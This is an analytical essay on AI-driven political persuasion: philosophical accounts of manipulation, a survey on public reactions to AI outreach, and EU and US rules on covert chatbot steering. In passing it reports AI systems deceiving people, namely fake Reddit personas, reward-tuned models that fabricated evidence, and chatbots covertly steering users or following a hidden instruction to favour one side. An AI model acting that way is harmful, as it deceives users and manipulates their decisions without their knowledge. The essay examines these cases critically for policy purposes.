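Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On their account, influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers drinking instead, the smokers' guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

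Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to move someone away from the ideals of having true beliefs, wanting what they have reason to want, and feeling emotions that fit the situation. The manipulator might lie, tempt them, or frighten them about something that isn't dangerous. Noggle judges the attempt by the persuader's own view of those ideals. A campaigner who is sincerely terrified of a harmless policy and spreads that terror is therefore not manipulating people, even though the campaigner is mistaken.

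In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Michael Klenk argues that persuaders manipulate when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons to do so. This is manipulation even if the person has excellent reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he calls this the indifference view.

Each account has trouble with some cases. For the hidden-influence account, these include guilt trips and nagging, which are hard to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly call them manipulation. Defenders of the account reply that someone who knows about the pressure either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for bad reasons, which leaves the decision their own. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation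 once the target notices it, so whether a car dealer has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer is. He worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators.

Noggle's account is hard to apply when the influence improves someone's beliefs or decisions. Suppose your friends secretly arrange for you to come across accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain, and you decide not to drink that night. Your beliefs are true and your decision is sensible, but you might well feel manipulated when you find out.

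Klenk's account of manipulation is broad enough to include a parent who distracts a toddler from a hot stove instead of explaining the danger. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, so calling something manipulative in his sense doesn't settle whether it was acceptable.

### A fake persona, a tested argument and a partisan chatbot

The table applies the three accounts to a fake persona like those on Reddit, to a true but one-sided argument that a campaign chose because it scored well, and to a chatbot that says which party it works for.

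| | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake persona | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| True, one-sided argument chosen for its score | Only if people can't tell that someone with an interest chose it | Only if the persuader means it to mislead | Manipulative if the score was all that mattered |
| Openly partisan chatbot | Not manipulative, unless it hides something else | Depends on what it says | Depends on how it chooses what to say |

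The fake persona was wrong under all three accounts. It hid who was speaking and gave readers a false belief about where the story came from. The story also couldn't reveal a reason, because the experience it offered as evidence had never happened.

Whether a one-sided argument is hidden influence depends on whether readers can tell that it was chosen to persuade them. Suppose a party tests 20 accurate arguments for free buses and prints the most persuasive one on a leaflet: fares keep poor people from getting to work. The leaflet carries the party's logo, so readers can assume that the party picked its best argument, and the influence isn't hidden. If an apparently neutral chatbot gave the same argument, the influence would be hidden, because users wouldn't expect a party to have chosen it.

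On Noggle's account, the campaign is manipulative if it is trying to mislead. The party is manipulating people with a true statement if it knows that free buses would mean closing a third of the routes and chooses its argument so that nobody thinks about routes, but not if it honestly believes that access to work matters most.

On Klenk's account, whether a campaign manipulates people depends on the rule it uses to select its messages. A campaign that sends out whatever scores best would have sent a misleading slogan if that had scored better, so it manipulates people even when the best-scoring message is a good argument. Systems tuned on measured attitudes are an unusually clear example, because their makers have written the selection rule down. The reward for the courtroom prosecutors, for example, did not refer to reasons. A campaign could avoid the charge of manipulation by first discarding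 every argument that it wouldn't defend to a well-informed opponent, and using the scores only to choose among the rest.

Labeling a partisan chatbot with its party removes the objection that its influence is hidden, provided it isn't also using a secret profile of the user. But a labeled chatbot can still make false claims, and users can't tell from the label how it picks its replies. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had a similar weakness.

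Indifference to reasons fits tuned systems best of the three accounts, because it can be applied to the reward before anyone has talked to the chatbot. But it is too broad to be a test of legitimacy, since a political party that tests honest leaflets would often fail it.

### The case for testing messages

Political parties have used polls for about as long as modern polling has existed. Emil Hurja was analysing polls for Franklin Roosevelt's campaign in 1932. A party that never asked people what they thought would represent them poorly, and few people think a party should choose its words without considering how voters will react.

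Testing can also improve an argument. If the case for free buses becomes more persuasive once it explains that no routes will close, people were probably worried about their routes. The explanation leaves readers better informed. The British chatbot experiments offer some support for this, because the most persuasive strategy was to give people facts and evidence.

In his 1947 essay *The Engineering of Consent*, the publicist Edward Bernays called organised persuasion "the very essence of the democratic process, the freedom to persuade and suggest". He wanted leaders to study the public thoroughly before trying to win its agreement, and thought that in a crisis they often couldn't wait for people to understand an issue. He admitted that demagogues could use the same techniques.

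His appeal to freedom is a strong argument against banning message tests. A state that decided which true arguments a party could use, or how the party could choose them, would have dangerous power over its opponents. His point about crises is much weaker, because there he defends winning people's agreement before they understand, which is what critics of tuned persuasion object to.

Defenders can add that some selection is unavoidable. A leaflet has to begin with something, and choosing at random would not make it more honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle anyone to push a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The comparison shows only that some deliberate influence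 is wrong even when some influence is unavoidable, and choosing the clearest honest argument isn't much like pushing someone off a train.

### Autonomy, power and public argument

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to autonomy, people's ability to make their own decisions. This harm doesn't show up in a score, since an honest explanation and a false rumour can raise the score equally. The facts-and-evidence strategy in the British experiments also produced more false claims. The defence that tested messages answer real concerns may be right about a particular message, but someone has to check that message, because a higher score isn't enough evidence.

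One way to check whether a message is manipulative is to imagine telling people why they received it. A political party could happily say it was writing about bus routes because many residents had asked about them. It would be less willing to say it had mentioned crime because its data showed the reader lived alone and frightened easily. If a message would stop working once people knew the reason for it, it probably depends on something they wouldn't accept.

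A second objection concerns unequal power. On r/changemyview, the system could read a hundred of an author's posts and comments, while the only thing the author knew about the account might be false. Campaigns that test messages on thousands of people learn what works on their audience without sharing it with them. By the earlier estimate, testing also helps rich campaigns more than poor ones. MPs raised a related complaint about government surveys in 1940, when one of them wanted Parliament to see the results.

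Competition reduces this problem when both sides can afford tests and voters hear from both. It doesn't help when a company steers its own chatbot, because no opponent takes part in the conversation.

The last objection is that a one-sided case does more harm when it is made in private, because others have less chance to answer it. If a party puts its bus argument on a poster, local reporters can ask about the routes and a rival can print the cost. If a chatbot privately gives each voter a different argument, opponents don't know what to answer, and the party can promise lower taxes to one person and better services to the next. Voters who later talk to each other may find that they backed the same candidate for incompatible reasons.

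The Reddit comments were at least public, so other users could dispute them at the time and researchers could study them afterwards. But secrecy can still damage a public forum. Retraction Watch reports that Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots on r/changemyview, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A loss of trust would affect everyone who uses the forum, including people who never encountered one of the accounts, so asking each target for consent wouldn't fully address it. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that researchers should also consult the community.

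These objections don't apply to much of message testing. If a party tests honest arguments and prints the most persuasive one on a poster, the main objection is that it has more money than its rivals. All three objections apply to a chatbot whose sponsor is hidden and which keeps using whatever persuades each user.

### How people judge AI outreach

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people what they thought of AI persuasion itself, whereas most experiments measure whether it changes people's minds. They preregistered their predictions, then surveyed 1,800 people in Britain in February 2026 and 1,800 in the United States in March.

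Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to start a conversation. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform people or persuade them, and whether it used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each of these two factors changed the average answer.

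| | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | +0.02* | −0.03* |
| Feels like a threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptable | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
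| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

\* Could be due to chance.

The effects were moderate. Among Americans, using AI lowered acceptability by about 0.38 standard deviations, and an intention to persuade raised the sense of threat by about 0.51. The intention to persuade mainly made people feel their freedom was under threat, while the use of AI did more to make the contact seem improper. In an unplanned analysis, AI had a larger effect than persuasion on agreement that "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate".

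Using AI made no detectable difference to how willing people were to take part. Average willingness was already below the middle of the scale, so it may have had little room to fall. A campaign that tracked only its response rate could therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to react especially badly to the combination of AI and persuasion. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in Britain the combined penalty was smaller than the sum of the separate penalties for AI and persuasion on four of the six measures. When the British campaign aimed only to inform people, using AI lowered its expected positive impact by about half a point. When it aimed to persuade them, the drop was about a tenth of a point, which could be due to chance. AI-assisted persuasion still got the worst ratings overall, but adding AI hurt ratings more for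 informational outreach, which seems easiest to defend.

The participants judged a description of a campaign, and nobody contacted them. The campaign always opposed their view on an issue they cared about, which probably made them dislike the persuasion more than they would have on a minor issue or from a campaign that agreed with them. It was also always open about its purpose and its use of AI. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to discovering a secret chatbot, but it shows that being honest puts a campaign at a disadvantage. That gives campaigns a motive to hide their chatbots wherever the law allows it.

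### Why acceptance doesn't settle legitimacy

An openly identified chatbot that only explains a party's policies does little that would be wrong under any of the three accounts, yet people rated it lower for being a machine. They may have good reasons, such as wanting to talk to someone accountable for what they say. They may also just find it unfamiliar, in which case the ratings could change within a few years even if the chatbot's behavior stays the same.

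The readers whom the bookselling chatbot steered were as satisfied as the others, but their satisfaction couldn't make the steering legitimate, because most of them didn't know about it. Acceptance matters morally when people know what they are accepting and can refuse it, and covert persuasion prevents both.

Public opinion still matters morally. It can reveal harms that a philosopher or an engineer has overlooked, as the moderators' complaint did, and a democracy needs campaign rules that most people can tolerate. But acceptance of AI outreach is itself a measured attitude, and a company could tune messages to raise it. If high ratings were enough to make persuasion legitimate, a persuasive enough company could legitimize its own conduct by persuading people to approve of it.

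## European and American rules on manipulation and political targeting

European law bans some kinds of AI manipulation. American law protects most political persuasion, including much that is false, but punishes companies that deceive their customers. Under either system, an individual will struggle to prove that a chatbot changed their vote, so the most useful rules don't require such proof.

Two invented cases show how the rules differ. In both, a city is about to hold a referendum on free buses. In the first, the Yes campaign hires a firm to build a chatbot, which tells users at the start that it is an AI working for the campaign. The firm has tuned it on survey data to send the reply expected to raise support most. In the second, the company behind a popular general chatbot secretly instructs it to favour free buses whenever transport comes up.

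### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned AI systems that distort behaviour through "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone several other duties and ban sexual deepfakes, but left the manipulation ban unchanged. The maximum fine for breaking this ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

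According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a regulator has to establish every part of the definition, starting with the technique. Someone who asks a general chatbot about buses expects an honest answer, so a secret instruction to favour one side looks deceptive. The campaign chatbot discloses whom it works for, but tuning may still have taught it to mislead. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. If so, the ban could cover systems like the courtroom prosecutors, which nobody had told to fabricate evidence.

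The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The hidden instruction and the reward used to tune the campaign chatbot are both evidence of such an aim. To prove an effect, a regulator would want evidence about votes, signatures or purchases, because survey answers record only attitudes, and the petition experiments showed that attitudes and behaviour can be loosely connected.

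The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. True arguments about bus fares would leave voters better informed, but false claims, or answers that always leave out the cost, could qualify. Even then, it is hard to prove that the chatbot changed a particular person's vote. Suppose 50 of every 100 users would have voted Yes anyway, and the hidden instruction raises that to 51, which is about the effect in the eight-week experiment. The chance that the chatbot changed any given Yes voter's decision is then 1 in 51, or about 2%.

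A book buyer would have a better case. In the shopping experiment, 61.2% chose a sponsored book after persuasion, compared with 26.8% with chat placement alone. The chance that persuasion explains a particular choice of a sponsored book in the first group is therefore (61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2, or 56%. (Both calculations assume that the chatbot put nobody off.) The ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator with a randomised comparison might not need to identify which voters had changed their minds.

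Finally, the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that steers someone in debt towards a payday lender could easily meet that condition. A Yes vote on buses is much harder to call a significant harm, however the chatbot won it. The ban does include harm to other people, and the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions harms that accumulate over time. Even so, many political cases would probably not meet the condition.

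The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the ban in detail but are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case needs its own assessment. Under *Recital 29*, common and lawful commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves, which gives advertisers some reassurance. Zhong's *Regulating AI* (2024) addresses the complaint that the ban protects people too little, and proposes stronger wording.

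### Disclosure and complaints under the AI Act

The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Both bus chatbots could comply without disclosing which side they favour or who is paying. A separate duty requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Such a mark might help to show that a leaflet came from an AI, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden instruction.

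Systems intended to influence votes are on the Act's "high-risk" list, so their makers will have to assess risks and keep logs and technical documents. The EU has postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* argues that it is very difficult to bring any AI application into this category. The definition depends on a system's intended purpose, and a company that hides an instruction is unlikely to document the real purpose.

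Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a regulator, even if they have lost nothing. The Commission's AI Office oversees most chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms. National authorities oversee most others, including any that a campaign's contractor builds on another company's model.

Since the July amendment, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain how it works and preserve the data. These powers matter in the second case because a company can delete a sentence from a system prompt in seconds. The accused company has a right to see the AI Office's file, but the amendment doesn't give that right to the person who complained. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies.

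### Political advertising and data about opinions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising in any medium. According to the European Commission, it has fully applied since 10 October 2025. Political advertising here includes messages from parties, candidates and campaigns. It also includes messages from anyone else if they are both designed to influence a vote or the making of a law and capable of doing so.

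A firm that publishes advertisements for a campaign must label each one as political, name the sponsor and say whether the advertisement was targeted. It must also provide a notice with further details, such as the amount spent. If the advertiser uses personal data to target an online advertisement, viewers must be able to find out which groups the advertiser chose, why, and what part AI played.

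The labelling duties apply to paid services. A party that builds a chatbot with its own staff, or an AI company that promotes a policy on its own initiative, has to follow only the rules on targeting. The same sentence about buses could therefore need a label if the Yes campaign paid for it, but not if the chatbot's owner promoted it out of support for free buses.

Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by political opinion, religion, health or other sensitive characteristics, even with consent. This ban also covers characteristics the advertiser has guessed, whether or not the guess is right. Parties writing to their members and subscribers are exempt, provided they don't use personal data to select who gets which message.

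Political opinions already had special protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company needs a specific legal ground to process them, such as explicit consent. People can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, complain to a data-protection authority and sue for damage. In a 2023 case, an Austrian man sought €1,000 from the postal service because it had calculated that he was likely to favour a party he found offensive. The EU's Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle someone to compensation, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

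These rules are hard to apply to conversations. If someone tells the campaign chatbot that they never vote for the left, and the chatbot chooses its next argument accordingly, it may be targeting them by political opinion. The campaign could reply that the chatbot is only answering what the person said. The regulation's definition of targeting doesn't clearly settle whether this counts.

A campaign can also tune messages without using data about the people who receive them. It could survey 10,000 consenting people, learn that the argument about fares works best, and send that argument to everyone. In the British experiments, a reward model made some chatbots more persuasive than personalisation did, so Europe's strictest rules on political advertising may restrict the less effective method.

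Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, blaming the EU's regulation on political advertising. Campaigns can still publish unpaid posts, send messages and run chatbots, but charities and small parties lost a cheap way to reach people. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopedia article, reports warnings that the regulation could discourage groups from speaking about abortion or domestic violence while lawmakers are considering those subjects.

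### American speech and consumer law

In the United States, the First Amendment protects political speech from government restriction, and it also protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Four years later, a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. A ban on manipulative political argument would face the same objection. European-style limits on targeting could also be vulnerable, since in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing.

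Courts are more willing to let governments require speakers to identify themselves. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices also upheld disclosure rules for political advertisements. But the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, so not every disclosure rule is constitutional.

Businesses have less freedom to mislead their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that the claim or omission led anyone to buy anything. A shopping chatbot that hid its sponsorship would be a fairly ordinary case. The FTC doesn't police the truth of political advertisements, because its statute concerns commerce. Private citizens can't sue under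 that statute, but most states have similar laws that let customers sue, usually only if they have lost money.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to mislead them and influence a vote or a sale. Operators who disclose that they are using a bot are not liable under the law. By the end of 2025, more than two dozen states had laws on AI in election material, mostly on deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos).

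Some of those laws have failed in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws challenged by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. One law banned distributing deceptive AI-generated election content, and the judge held that it violated the First Amendment. The other required large platforms to remove such content, which conflicted with their federal protection from liability for users' posts. The case did not concern the bot law.

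OpenAI supports a federal bill against knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. As Bernard points out, the bill doesn't appear to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the content. It also wouldn't apply to the argument about buses, because that argument concerns a policy rather than a candidate.

### Contesting the two chatbots

The table shows the most promising complaint in each case.

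| Case | Who could complain | What they would have to prove | Evidence they could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, EU | Anyone, to an advertising or data-protection regulator | A missing label, or unlawful use of personal data | Their own transcript and profile |
| Campaign chatbot, US | Someone it falsely accused, in a defamation suit | A damaging falsehood and, for a public figure, that the campaign knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk | The transcript, and internal records if the suit proceeds |
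| Hidden instruction, EU | Anyone, to the AI Office | Every part of the manipulation ban | Audit results; the AI Office can obtain the instruction |
| Hidden instruction, US | The FTC, a state attorney general or, in some states, a paying customer | That the company misled users about its product | Public promises and audits; internal records through an investigation or lawsuit |

In Europe, the No campaign may be better placed than a voter to contest the campaign chatbot. Rival political actors, journalists and approved researchers can request the firm's records on sponsorship, spending and targeting, and the firm must normally answer within a month, but ordinary voters don't have this right. The records wouldn't have to include replies that the chatbot generated but didn't send, so even a successful request might not show what the tuning had favoured. In the last month before a vote, all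 but the smaller publishers must process complaints about advertisements within 48 hours. The regulator can fine the firm up to 6% of its annual turnover, but the fine may come too late to affect the referendum.

An American voter has few legal grounds for complaint if a campaign chatbot identifies itself and breaks no other law. The voter would have a much better case if the campaign used an AI-generated voice to call their mobile phone without their consent. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under the law on robocalls, which lets people sue for $500 per call without having to prove any persuasion.

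The company that supplies the model may be able to act sooner than a court. OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages covers ballot measures as well as candidates. If the firm had used an OpenAI model, a voter could report the firm, and OpenAI could check its records and cut off access. That would be a private decision under OpenAI's rules, and another provider might allow the same chatbot.

In the second case, the AI Office could probably prove that the instruction existed but might fail to prove significant harm. If the Yes campaign had paid for the instruction, the advertising regulation would be easier to use, because it would require the answers to carry labels naming the sponsor. Without a sponsor, a better approach in either system might be to show that the company had lied about its product. OpenAI, for example, says it monitors bias to keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral".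 If a company promised this while secretly favouring free buses, the FTC could treat the promise as a false claim. European consumer law also prohibits such misleading claims.

Such a case would resemble the FTC's action against Cambridge Analytica over its false promise about data, and it wouldn't require evidence that anyone's vote had changed. A chatbot company could argue that "neutral" is too vague to be false, but a written instruction to favour one side would be strong evidence against the company. A customer suing alone would have more trouble, because many companies' terms require private arbitration and someone using a free chatbot may have lost no money.

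This approach gives companies a reason to promise nothing. Bernard cites a report that xAI's chatbot will readily endorse candidates. A company that openly gives its chatbot political views hasn't deceived customers about its neutrality, and it may have a constitutional right to give the chatbot those views. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that platforms' choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech. Even if courts protect a chatbot's political views, its maker would still have no right to lie about the product.

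### Bans, labels and lawful advocacy

The main objection to banning manipulation is that nobody can be sure where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so companies facing large fines will avoid lawful advocacy too. Google and Meta's withdrawal shows that this can happen, although the rules they objected to covered labels, consent and targeting rather than manipulation. Officials can also misuse broad powers. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. An official who could ban "manipulative" arguments about free buses might be tempted to find manipulation mainly in the arguments they disagree with.

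Supporters of a ban reply that disclosure alone changes little, and the weak effect of labels in the book experiment supports them. That is a good reason not to rely on labels to protect users, but a disclosure rule also helps regulators. If a company has to say whom its chatbot works for, a regulator can check the answer against contracts and instructions without judging whether an argument about buses is manipulative. Disclosure rules are therefore easier to enforce than a broad ban and less dangerous to lawful advocacy. They do little about a chatbot that openly works for a campaign and persuades people with carefully chosen half-truths, but a ban that could reliably catch those would give officials a great deal of power over ordinary campaigning.

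The EU could close part of the gap by requiring AI companies to disclose deliberate political steering even when nobody pays for it. Regulators could also require large providers to keep dated copies of their system prompts and the rewards used in post-training. US courts might resist the disclosure rule, particularly if a company claimed that its chatbot's views were its own speech. The record-keeping rule would be easier to defend because it wouldn't dictate what a chatbot said. Investigators would still need technical tests to find steering that came from the training data.
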